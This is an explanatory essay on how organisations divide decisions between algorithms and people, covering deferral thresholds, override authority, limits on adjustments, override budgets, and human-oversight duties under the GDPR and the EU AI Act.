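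| | GPT-4o without internet | GPT-5.6 Sol with internet |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements people decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain over full automation | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

(The gains differ slightly from the rounded percentages. The 2.3 points for GPT-4o is a prediction from the July data, and the gain in the September test was 1.6.)

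With Sol, people would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but most of those lie near the edge of the range, where a person is only slightly better than the AI, so the gain from involving people almost disappears. Letting people override the AI on any statement also works less well with Sol. By these estimates, people with GPT-4o's advice are slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone, but people with Sol's advice are 3.4 points less accurate than Sol alone.

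Even the 0.4 points may be too high. When GPT-4o gave a probability near 50%, it often had no way to look up the fact, while a participant could find the right Wikipedia page. Sol can search for that page itself. If it still gives 50%, the page may be missing or unclear, and a person will probably struggle too. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held for all of Sol's apparent errors, its real error rate would be about 5%, leaving people less to correct.

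These results may not carry over to tasks in which people know something the AI can't look up. Everything relevant to a Wikipedia statement is public text, so a better AI can find it. But in the Henderson emergency room, the nurse had to look at the patient to see the catheter. Suppose half the patients with a certain record will come to harm, and only a physical examination shows which half. A perfect model of the records would still give each of them a 50% chance of harm. The rule would keep sending them to a physician, and V(0.5) might be close to 1. The number of such patients would not fall as the AI improved, unless the hospital gave it new inputs.

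### When the algorithm is confident and wrong

In that example, the missing fact makes the algorithm's prediction uncertain, so the case goes to a person. But a prediction can also be confident when a crucial fact is missing, as with the professor's broken leg. The equation gave a 0.84 probability that he would go to the cinema, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to people might never have sent his. This can happen even with a well-calibrated algorithm, because 84% can be exactly right for professors in general and badly wrong for one of them.

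Suppose an algorithm gives each of 1,000 patients a 5% chance of coming to harm if sent home, and 50 of them would. In 20 of those 50, a physician at the bedside would notice a warning sign that is missing from the records. If physicians examine everyone, they admit these 20 but also 40 patients who would have been fine. They make 930 correct decisions, while an algorithm that sends everyone home makes 950. V(0.05) is therefore 93%, below the algorithm's 95%, so the rule automates the whole group and the 20 patients go home without a physician examining them.

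The rule is correct if all errors count equally, because the physicians' false alarms outnumber their catches. But the result can reverse when some errors are worse than others, as it did for the bank. If missing a harmed patient is ten times as bad as a needless admission, the examinations prevent as much harm as 200 needless admissions would do, and cause only 40. The designer can allow for this by defining V as the expected benefit of a decision instead of the chance that it is correct.

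V(x) also measures how people decide now, and they may be able to decide better. A low value may mean that physicians know nothing useful about these patients, or that they know something useful but raise so many false alarms that they cancel out the benefit. In the second case, a higher threshold for overriding could make their knowledge useful. The pairing test for private information can help distinguish these cases.

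There is some evidence that people know useful things even where algorithms leave little doubt. Guidelines recommend considering admission for bleeding patients around a score of 2, yet Alur and colleagues found that physicians' decisions still helped to separate safer patients from riskier ones at scores of 6 to 11. Agreement between algorithms can also be misleading. In the X-ray study, radiologists could clear some healthy patients whom all eight algorithms had marked as ill. Alur and colleagues point out that models built from similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so automating whenever several models agree may remove people from some of the cases where they can help most.

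Faulty inputs create the same danger. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could catch understated scores because they read every referral. If the county had automatically closed the lowest-scoring cases, nobody would have read them. The designer would also stop learning how people perform on automated cases. Sending a small random share of the confident cases to people would show whether V(x) had changed, though a small sample could easily miss very rare exceptions.

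Hidden facts can also mislead an algorithm during training. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mostly to frail patients but don't record frailty. The drug will look more harmful than it is, and a model may confidently recommend against it. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes a deferral method for such data. The method allows for unrecorded facts having affected who received each treatment, within limits, and searches for a division of cases that still works. This can make the algorithm rely more cautiously on past treatment data, but it still can't identify which current patients are frail.

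### Does showing uncertainty help?

If people keep the final say on every case, a designer can show them how uncertain the algorithm is and hope they look harder at the doubtful ones. This doesn't solve the broken-leg problem. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a model can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low, so people need other evidence to find those errors.

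The evidence is mixed even for doubtful cases. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people were less confident in their decisions when they saw a forecast with its uncertainty than when they saw the forecast alone. Adding the forecast's past accuracy made no significant difference. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task, so we can infer little from the drop in confidence about whether their schedules got better or worse.

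*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a college applicant's outcome depends on an arbitrary choice between two reasonable models. The researchers built two similarly accurate models, trained on slightly different past years, and used them to score 19,545 applications to a selective American university from 1 to 10. They randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see for each applicant. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points. Despite the paper's title, the officers never saw any measure of uncertainty, so the experiment does not directly address how to divide cases between the algorithm and people.

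Admission apparently did not depend much on which score officers saw. Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could be zero or as large as about 1 point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so 1 point would be a quarter of their chance. The result rules out that officers simply followed the score, but not that it had a modest influence.

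This is a point in favour of leaving such decisions to people. If the university had automatically rejected everyone below a certain score, many applicants' results would have depended on which model it happened to use. But the experiment can't show whether the officers used the scores well. They may have ignored the scores, or taken them seriously but treated small differences as unimportant. The university had told them to use the score as a rough guide to where to focus, and they also had essays and recommendation letters to consider.

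The university could test whether showing uncertainty changes decisions by giving some officers both models' scores and others only one. It would still have no agreed way to tell whether any changes were improvements, because officers are trying to admit a class that meets several goals at once, and no later outcome shows which applicants they should have admitted.

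## Who should be able to override, and on what terms

After an organisation decides which cases people will handle, it must decide whether their decisions are final. It can also set conditions, such as a limit on how far or how often they may depart from the algorithm. These terms affect how people use what they know, and perhaps how hard they work to learn more.

### How the final say affects effort

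*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that gives the final say to either a person or an AI. In one example, a lorry driver may cope with unusual roadworks better than the software, but may also want to go through a friend's town for lunch.

Suppose the company gets 1 from its best route and α from the driver's favourite, while the driver gets 1 from her favourite and β from the company's best. Some routes are so bad that nobody would choose a route without knowing its value, and a safe fallback gives both sides 0. The AI identifies the value of every route with probability E, its reliability, and when it does, it recommends the company's best. The driver learns the same values with probability e, her effort, which reduces her payoff by e²/2.

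If the driver has final authority, she takes her favourite route whenever she has learned the routes, and otherwise follows the AI. The company gets

eα + (1 − e)E.

If the AI has final authority, the driver's choice counts only when the AI has found nothing. The company then gets

E + (1 − E)eα.

A driver with authority gets a payoff of 1 if she learns the routes, compared with an expected Eβ if she relies on the AI, so she chooses effort e = 1 − Eβ. Without authority, what she learns matters only when the AI fails, so she chooses e = 1 − E. Since β is at most 1, she works at least as hard with authority as without it. The table uses α = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

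| AI's reliability (E) | Effort if she decides | Effort if the AI decides | Company's result if she decides | Company's result if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.819 | 0.756 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.725 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.806 |
| 0.875 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.909 |

Letting the driver decide benefits the company only because she puts in more effort. If she worked equally hard either way, the company would lose eE(1 − α) by giving her the final say, because she would sometimes replace its best route with her own. At E = 0.5, for example, an effort of 0.5 would earn the company 0.70 if she had the final say and 0.725 if the AI did. When the AI is very reliable, her extra effort adds too little to make up for that loss.

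With this effort cost, the driver should decide when (2α − 1 − αβ) is greater than (α − β)E. In the example, that means whenever E is below 0.875. With β still at 0.5, the AI should always decide if α is below two-thirds. (The condition that Athey and colleagues print for this kind of effort cost appears to have the ratio of efforts upside down, so these comparisons come directly from the payoffs.)

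In this example, the company would earn 0.90 with no AI, because a driver with nothing to fall back on would search until she was certain to learn the routes. That is more than the company gets from either arrangement until E reaches about 0.89. The driver reaches certainty only because the example uses a simple cost function. In Athey and colleagues' general model, the last bit of certainty takes too much effort to be worth pursuing. But they show that a better AI can still leave the organisation worse off if people's effort falls fast enough in response. An organisation might also gain from an AI whose recommendations its staff dislike, since the staff would work harder to avoid them.

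The model assumes that a driver who thinks she has learned the routes is always right. But many of the judges and merchants in earlier sections were wrong when they overrode an algorithm, and an organisation has to weigh those errors against the extra effort.

### Whether a better AI makes people careless

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, makes a related argument in which the person always has the final say. Suppose a recruiter can always get the right answer by checking a CV thoroughly, but thinks this is worth the effort only if she would otherwise have more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If her AI is right 75% of the time, she checks every CV and gets them all right. If it is right 85% of the time, she stops checking and gets 85% right. She is better off because she avoids the work, but her employer is worse off.

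Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 applications for a software job purely on the applicant's mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so there was a correct answer for each. Recruiters worked either without an AI or with one of three, and knew how accurate theirs was. They got feedback on the first 12 applications, and the results cover the other 32. In the table, the figure for each AI is the average without an AI plus that AI's estimated effect.

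| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent far longer on each application than those with the better one, a statistically clear difference. The evidence that they also made better decisions is thin. The gap of 1 percentage point could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5), and the difference was borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05) on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence.

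The results also fit the title poorly. Recruiters who had fallen asleep at the wheel would have accepted every recommendation from the 85% accurate AI and been right 85% of the time. The recruiters in the study were right only 74% of the time because they overrode it in about a quarter of cases, and the published rates imply that only about three in ten of those overrides were correct. They also didn't work noticeably less than recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50% longer on each application than those working alone. Employers would gain much more from fewer overrides of the better AI than from buying a worse one.

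Theory doesn't settle the matter either. In Dell'Acqua's model, a check costs the same however sure the recruiter already is. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, assume instead that the cost of information depends on how much uncertainty it removes. They prove that AI advice then never makes decisions worse on average if there are only two possibilities, such as an applicant being good enough or not, but that it can if there are three. In their example, a patient may have a mild condition that treatment helps a little, a severe one that it helps a lot, or one that makes treatment harmful. Without advice, the doctor orders tests before deciding. Advice can make her sure enough to skip tests that would have improved her decisions. Their result assumes that she interprets the advice correctly, but the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did not.

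All the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment had the final say, so the experiment cannot show whether taking that authority away would have reduced their effort. The prediction that authority makes people work harder is plausible but still needs a direct test.

### Authority for everyone, for no one or for the best performers

If everyone can override, the organisation can use all the private information its staff have and benefits from any extra effort that authority encourages, but their mistakes and private motives also affect decisions. If nobody can, decisions are consistent, but no one can correct the algorithm when it misses an unusual fact, such as the broken leg that will keep a professor from going to the cinema. Some organisations can't choose this second option because the law requires a human decision.

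An obvious compromise is to let only people with a good record override the algorithm, but those who can beat it are hard to identify. About 10% of the judges in the bail study did so, and a court would gain a great deal if it could leave the final say to them alone.

Suppose correct and wrong overrides matter equally, so a person's overrides help if more than half are right. A manager whose true rate is 55% is worth having. To tell her from someone who is right 50% of the time, with a 5% risk of passing a person who is merely guessing and an 80% chance of passing her, an organisation needs about

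[(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.497) / 0.05]² ≈ 620

overrides. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance, 0.5 and 0.497 are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong result at the two rates, and 0.05 is the difference between the rates. A true rate of 60% would take about 155 overrides to establish, and 70% fewer than 40, so an organisation can quickly identify only people who are very good.

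The judges in the bail study each made about 115 overrides in three and a half years. At that pace, a judge would need more than 18 years to make 620, and the court would see the outcomes of fewer than half, because it learns nothing from overrides that keep someone in jail.

Testing many people at once adds another problem, because some will pass by luck. Suppose a company has 100 managers, of whom 10 are right 55% of the time and 90 are right half the time, and it judges each on 100 overrides. Two or three of the good managers would pass, along with about four of the others, so most of the managers who earned the right to override would have no skill at it. With 620 overrides each, eight of the good managers would pass, but so would four or five of the others.

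A person's override record also depends on the algorithm. A merchant who earned the authority to override by correcting crude forecasts may be unable to improve better ones.

No field test seems to have granted people override rights based on their individual records. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, studies the reverse, a policy that changes an AI's authority as evidence about it accumulates. The final decision is a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of a process the organisation has already validated. The AI's weight depends mainly on external evidence of its reliability, not on its stated confidence, and the same principle would suit people. In simulations, this policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly back to the validated process did better. The simulations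 involved no people, and Dixon scored every rule on the objective that the new policy is designed to maximise.

Granting authority by type of case is usually easier than granting it by person. If fifty merchants each make 13 overrides on new products, they make 650 in total. That is enough to show whether such overrides help on average, though not enough to judge any one merchant. Pooling overrides in this way showed a clear gain for new products in the first car-parts experiment. Unskilled people can still override within an approved type, but the organisation can learn from the evidence within months.

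### Limits on the size of a change

A cap lets people adjust a forecast or price by at most, say, 10%. This limits the damage from any one mistake while still allowing small corrections. But it also blocks the large corrections that someone with definite knowledge would make. A bakery manager who knows that a fair will raise demand 40 loaves above a forecast of 100 could add only 10.

The evidence suggests that such a cap would often block helpful changes. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, typically helped. A company with similar data would do better to cap only increases.

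Some companies might instead ban small changes, since these often waste time and do harm. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, tested this with 130 business students who acted as forecasters for a supermarket supplier. Each student saw a statistical forecast for each of 41 successive months and could change it. In nine of those months there was a sales promotion that the forecast did not account for. In seven others the students read rumours and managers' hunches, which were of little use. For one group, the system rejected any change below a minimum size. A second group could make any change but got a warning if they tried to adjust the forecast when there was no promotion, or failed to adjust it when there was one.

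| | No restrictions | Small changes banned | Warnings | Forecasts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of change | 23% | 31% | 17% | – |
| Average error | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Error in ordinary months | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% | 19.6% |
| Error in months with rumours | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% | 22.4% |
| Error in months with promotions | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 30.2% |

The ban backfired. When the system rejected a small change in a month with rumours, students made a larger one two-thirds of the time, and 79% of these larger changes made the forecast worse. The ban also discouraged useful changes, as students attempted an adjustment in 65% of promotion months, compared with 76% in the group without restrictions. Warnings did less harm, but students warned not to adjust did so anyway more than three-quarters of the time.

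A better restriction might be to accept changes only in promotion months. Students without any limits made the forecasts much more accurate in those months and less accurate in the others. If the system had accepted only their promotion-month changes, and they had made the same changes in those months, the average error would have been about 20.8%, lower than in any of the three groups and lower than if every forecast had been left alone. The company can enforce this restriction because it can verify a promotion. A similar rule would be much harder to write for child-protection workers, whose reasons don't fit a short list.

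### Reasons and second approval

Requiring a written reason for an override is one of the few conditions that have worked well in an experiment. Goodwin (2000) tested three ways of getting people to use statistical forecasts better when special events disturb the usual pattern. Accuracy improved when people had to record a reason for changing a forecast, and also when the forecast stood unless they explicitly asked to change it. Asking for an adjustment instead of a new forecast was less successful. According to Goodwin and colleagues, requiring reasons made people less likely to make unnecessary changes but no less likely to make helpful ones.

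This seems inconsistent with how often students ignored the warnings in the later experiment. One explanation is that people see a warning after they have made up their minds, and they can dismiss it with one click. If they have to write down a reason, they must first think of one, and those who are only reacting to a random bump in sales may notice that they don't have one.

Written reasons can also help an organisation improve its algorithm. If physicians keep writing "takes blood thinners", the hospital has found an input to add to its score. People can invent reasons, so an organisation should check whether overrides with a particular reason turn out well. *Against your better judgment?*, which combined a survey of 149 forecasters with four case studies, concluded that many organisations would forecast better if they limited adjustments, required written justification and assessed the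 results.

Requiring a second approval is stricter. In the earlier bank example, it prevented nearly all the false alarms and missed only a few more frauds, provided the two officers made independent mistakes. If the second officer reads the first one's reasons before looking at the file, she may just agree. A bank would do better to have her judge the case without knowing her colleague's decision, though that takes longer.

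Requiring approval may also discourage people from gathering information because, as in the lorry example, someone who expects her supervisor to reject her overrides has less to gain from it. An organisation can limit this effect by requiring approval only where a wrong override would do the most harm. Allegheny County, for example, required a supervisor's agreement to skip an investigation in a flagged case, but not to investigate a family with a low score.

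### A limited number of overrides

An organisation could also give each person a fixed number of overrides. Someone with only a few should save them for the cases where they matter most, so the limit encourages a high threshold for overriding without anyone having to define it.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out the best way to spend such a budget. In each period, the caseworker sees how much an override would gain and decides whether to use one. She should use it if the gain is at least as large as what she gives up by having one fewer override later. With τ periods left, counting the present one, and k overrides in hand, the threshold is

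V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

where V is the total she can expect from the remaining periods if she chooses well.

Suppose she has one override to use over two periods. In the last period, she should use it for any gain, because there is nothing to save it for. In the first, she should use it only if the gain is at least what she expects from saving it. Suppose also that in each period there is a 50% chance that an override would gain nothing, and otherwise it would gain 2, 10 or 30, with equal probability. The expected gain from saving it is then half the average of 2, 10 and 30, or 7, so in the first period she should pass up a gain of 2 and take a gain of 10 or 30. This rule earns her 11.3 on average over the two periods, compared with 10.5 if she uses the override at the first opportunity and 14 if she can override in both periods.

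Multiplying every gain by a thousand doesn't change when she should act, because the threshold rises by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides. Her timing does depend on how unequal the gains are. If the three possible gains were 2, 2 and 38, the average would still be 14 and the threshold 7, but she would use her override on the first day one time in six instead of one in three. A person whose overrides occasionally prevent a disaster should therefore be more patient than someone who makes many similar small improvements.

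Under this rule, identical cases get different decisions depending on how close the budget is to expiring. A gain of 2 isn't enough to justify an override on the first day, but it is on the second. A fixed charge for each override, or a fixed standard of evidence, would avoid this. A budget also helps only people who can tell which of their overrides are worth most. The model assumes that the caseworker knows each gain exactly, but one who is confident and wrong could use her whole budget on mistakes.

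Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed each household in either an emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no algorithm to advise them and no budget of overrides. The researchers trained a short decision tree on 34 facts about each household to predict the caseworkers' usual choices, and treated each placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override.

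Overrides varied with the space available. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19% lower. The odds of an override in the other direction were about 10% higher, though that difference could be due to chance. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were less common at weekends. Pokharel and colleagues describe this weekly pattern without attributing it to a cause, because staffing and the mix of households also change over the week.

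These results fit the idea that people ration their overrides, but they could also come from caseworkers simply placing families where there was room. We can't tell from the records whether the overrides helped anyone. The model also assumes that the official rule gives housing to the neediest household, while an override gives it to the household that would benefit most. An agency that wants housing to go to the neediest would see such overrides as changing its goal rather than improving its predictions, and might not want to allow even a few of them.

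### Information without authority

In all of these arrangements, someone can still overrule the algorithm. An organisation can instead feed people's judgments into the algorithm, which calculates how much weight to give them. This keeps the useful part of what people know and can correct for their noise and bias, but it requires enough past outcomes to estimate the weight, and it leaves no one to stop a plainly absurd decision.

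Asking people only for an adjustment works better than asking for a complete forecast, but according to *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, the advantage disappears for someone who always treats the same data in the same way. In Goodwin's experiment, asking for adjustments worked less well than requiring a reason, but the adjustments changed the forecast directly. An algorithm that takes adjustments as an input can shrink them if they tend to be too large.

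Alur and colleagues let the weight on a physician's judgments vary between groups of similar-looking cases, and it is zero in any group where those judgments don't track the outcomes. Her track record therefore earns her influence over the prediction, but not the right to make the decision. Their mathematics also covers richer input than a single number, such as written comments. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, use human judgment to train the forecasting model itself. The resulting forecasts were more accurate than those from four established methods, including letting people adjust the forecast and using their judgment as an ordinary input. They conclude that how much human judgment helps depends on how a company combines it with the algorithm.

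People may put less effort into information when they don't control the decision. In the lorry example with E = 0.5, the driver's effort falls from 0.75 to 0.50. But the loss isn't inevitable. In the spare-parts experiment reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, profitability rose even though merchants could change only the forecast that went into the stocking algorithm.

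People may also misreport what they know if they care about the result. A sales manager who wants full shelves has a reason to exaggerate demand. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, studies the extreme case of an informed person who wants the same thing whatever the truth is. For example, a business owner may know whether his firm is sound or shaky but want the largest possible loan either way. If an automated rule lends more to owners who say "sound", they will all say it. If the rule lends the same amount whatever they say, they have no reason to lie or to tell the truth. A lender that automates every decision therefore can't count on learning anything from the answers.

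Iakovlev shows that the lender can do better if a person decides some of the cases. Suppose that half the time a rule gives a full loan to anyone who says "sound" and nothing to anyone who says "shaky". The rest of the time, a loan officer lends according to what she infers from the answer. Applicants will give both answers only if each brings the same loan on average, so the officer must lend in full after "shaky" and nothing after "sound". That makes sense for her only if owners of sound firms say "shaky" and owners of shaky firms say "sound", which means she can tell from the answers which firms are sound.

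The automated half of the decisions would be exactly wrong here, so no bank should copy this example. Iakovlev's best design leaves most decisions to a rule that allows for how people will answer. Occasional human decisions give people a reason to answer informatively, and the rule then uses those answers. But the argument assumes that applicants work out a fairly subtle strategy and that they don't all give the same answer. With employees, a company can more simply compare each person's past reports with what happened, and discount the reports of any manager who always predicts high sales.

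### A procedure for setting authority

Most organisations have too little evidence at the start to know which of these arrangements suits them, so the initial terms should help them gather it. Many could sensibly start by letting people override the algorithm if they give a written reason, and requiring approval for overrides where a mistake would do serious damage.

The organisation should log the algorithm's decision and the person's in every case, along with the inputs, the version of the algorithm and the reason for any override. It needs to log agreements too, because otherwise it can't work out how often people override or how they choose which cases to override. It should also log requests for overrides that aren't granted.

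The organisation then has to score the overrides, taking into account how much harm each of the two kinds of error does. This is simple when the decision doesn't affect the outcome and the outcome is seen either way, as with a weather forecast, because the organisation can check whether the person or the algorithm was right each time they disagreed. Often it can't check, as when a shop keeps a product and never learns what would have happened if it had dropped it.

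In those cases, the organisation can decline a random share of overrides and follow the algorithm instead, where this is lawful and safe. The difference in average results between the overrides it carries out and those it declines is the average value of an override. Suppose 55% of overrides are right, so decisions are right 55% of the time when the override stands and 45% when it doesn't. Detecting that difference, with the same error risks as before, would take about 620 requests if half were declined, or about 1,700 if only one in ten were. Declining a few overrides should not discourage people much. In the lorry example, declining one in ten at random would reduce the driver's effort at E = 0.5 only from 0.75 to 0.725.

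A hospital can't ignore a physician's warning at random, and a court can't jail people for an experiment. They may be able to randomise something less drastic, as Colorado did when it randomly chose which families' scores its workers could see. If cases already reach judges or officers more or less at random, researchers can compare those judges or officers, as in the bail study. An organisation that automates some cases should keep sending a random few of those cases to people.

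Finally, the organisation should revise who has authority to override. It should start with types of case and with upward or downward changes, which it can measure best because they pool many people's overrides. A retailer whose merchants override well for new products and badly for old ones might let them override only for new products. The organisation can also consider individuals' records once they are long enough. If one reason for overriding keeps proving right, the organisation should try to build it into the algorithm. It should test overrides again after every significant update to the algorithm, because overrides that corrected the old version may only add errors to the new one.

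## Legal duties and reasons beyond accuracy

An organisation could follow that procedure, find that its overrides do more harm than good on average, and still have reasons to let a person make the final decision. Some of these reasons are moral, and EU law makes parts of them legal duties.

### Goals the algorithm leaves out

A bail algorithm doesn't account for how jail would affect a defendant's children or job, so a judge who releases him for those reasons may worsen the measured results but still make a good decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) describes the dilemma of judges, teachers and social workers, who are supposed to apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to each person's circumstances. There is no formula for how much consistency to give up for flexibility, or the reverse.

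A judge can defend almost any bad decision by appealing to a goal that nobody measured, but a court can check part of her claim. Suppose she says she overrides the algorithm for the sake of defendants' children. Then, among the people the algorithm would detain, those she releases should be parents more often than those she detains. If 40% of both groups are parents, concern for children explains little of what she does.

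Discretion can also let people pursue aims that the law forbids. Green cites several US studies in which judges with access to risk scores treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In the bail study, however, the more accurate judges also tended to be racially fairer. People may also fail to consider the goal that the algorithm omits. In experiments that Green cites, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and lay people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

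If a court can state the goal, it can often build it into the rule. For example, it could raise the risk threshold for detaining parents of young children from 30% to 40%, which would treat all such parents alike and let the public see the policy. That leaves overrides for considerations nobody could list in advance.

### Someone who can hear and answer

When an agency refuses someone a benefit, that person may want to make their case to somebody who can understand it, explain the decision and change it. Green cites research in which people saw algorithms' decisions as less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. The agency may owe the person a hearing even if it usually upholds its refusals.

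This supports a right of appeal more than a human final say in every case. An agency could let the algorithm decide and have a person hear objections. Green replies that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know they can appeal or can't afford to.

Appeals can also lead to different outcomes in similar cases. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses a benefit to 100 people in each of two districts. In the first district 60 of them appeal, but in the second only 20 do, because fewer people there have help with the forms. If the reviewer corrects 80% of the errors she sees, 52 people in the first district and 84 in the second still go without the benefit. The agency could reduce the gap by also sending her a random sample of uncontested refusals.

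Reviewers also differ from one another, so two applicants with the same facts may get different answers. A fixed formula avoids this, but it guarantees equal treatment only for people with the same recorded facts. The standard bleeding score gives the same result for two patients who differ only in whether they take blood thinners, though few doctors would consider their cases alike.

### Stopping a fault that repeats

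A faulty algorithm can repeat the same mistake in every office that uses it, while a careless official makes mistakes only in her own cases. A software fault at Allegheny County's hotline caused this kind of repeated error in its scores.

Suppose a benefits agency's automated system decides 100,000 claims a month, and a faulty update makes it wrongly refuse 2,000. Each of the agency's 500 caseworkers handles 200 claims and sees about four of the wrong refusals. A caseworker who overrides all four helps four people, but if she reports the fault to someone who can suspend the system, she may help all 2,000. The agency therefore needs a way to report faults and a person with the power to stop the system, and it could have both without letting every caseworker override the system.

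Caseworkers may not be the best people to detect problems either. If the refusal rate rises from 10% to 12%, a single caseworker handling 200 claims is unlikely to notice, because the rate among that many claims often varies by as much through chance. The same rise would be unmistakable across 100,000 claims.

A person whose job is to catch faults may also have no real way to catch them. An official who must approve 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, but she is the obvious person to blame when one goes wrong. Green gives the example of a man whom Detroit police arrested because of an incorrect face-recognition match. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation, and the chief noted that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. The officers could have investigated more carefully,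 but they had not chosen the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

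Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations could easily avoid it if having a clerk approve every recommendation were enough to take a decision outside the rule. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. The court noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that producing the score therefore counted as an automated decision, even if people at the bank took part in the later steps.

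This is a problem for anyone who wants overrides to be both rare and good. According to Green, several guidance documents say that regulators should treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But a loan officer who overrides a good algorithm only when she finds a forged document will agree with it nearly every time. Her override rate will be almost the same as that of a clerk who never opens the file. It would be better to check whether she has the time, information and authority to decide otherwise.

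The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
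- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where two checks are considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

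Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to override the system, not that a person decide every case. It appears to allow some cases to be automated if an overseer can step in, although Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply to those cases.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were delayed. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

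The Omnibus generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could keep using a hiring tool from 2026 without meeting Article 14, as long as the tool stays much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

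Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that they all assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that nearly all the evidence is against this. People follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably fix the problem. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

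Green also thinks these rules do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if judges may not let it change a sentence, and that a court worried about the score's quality should have examined it.

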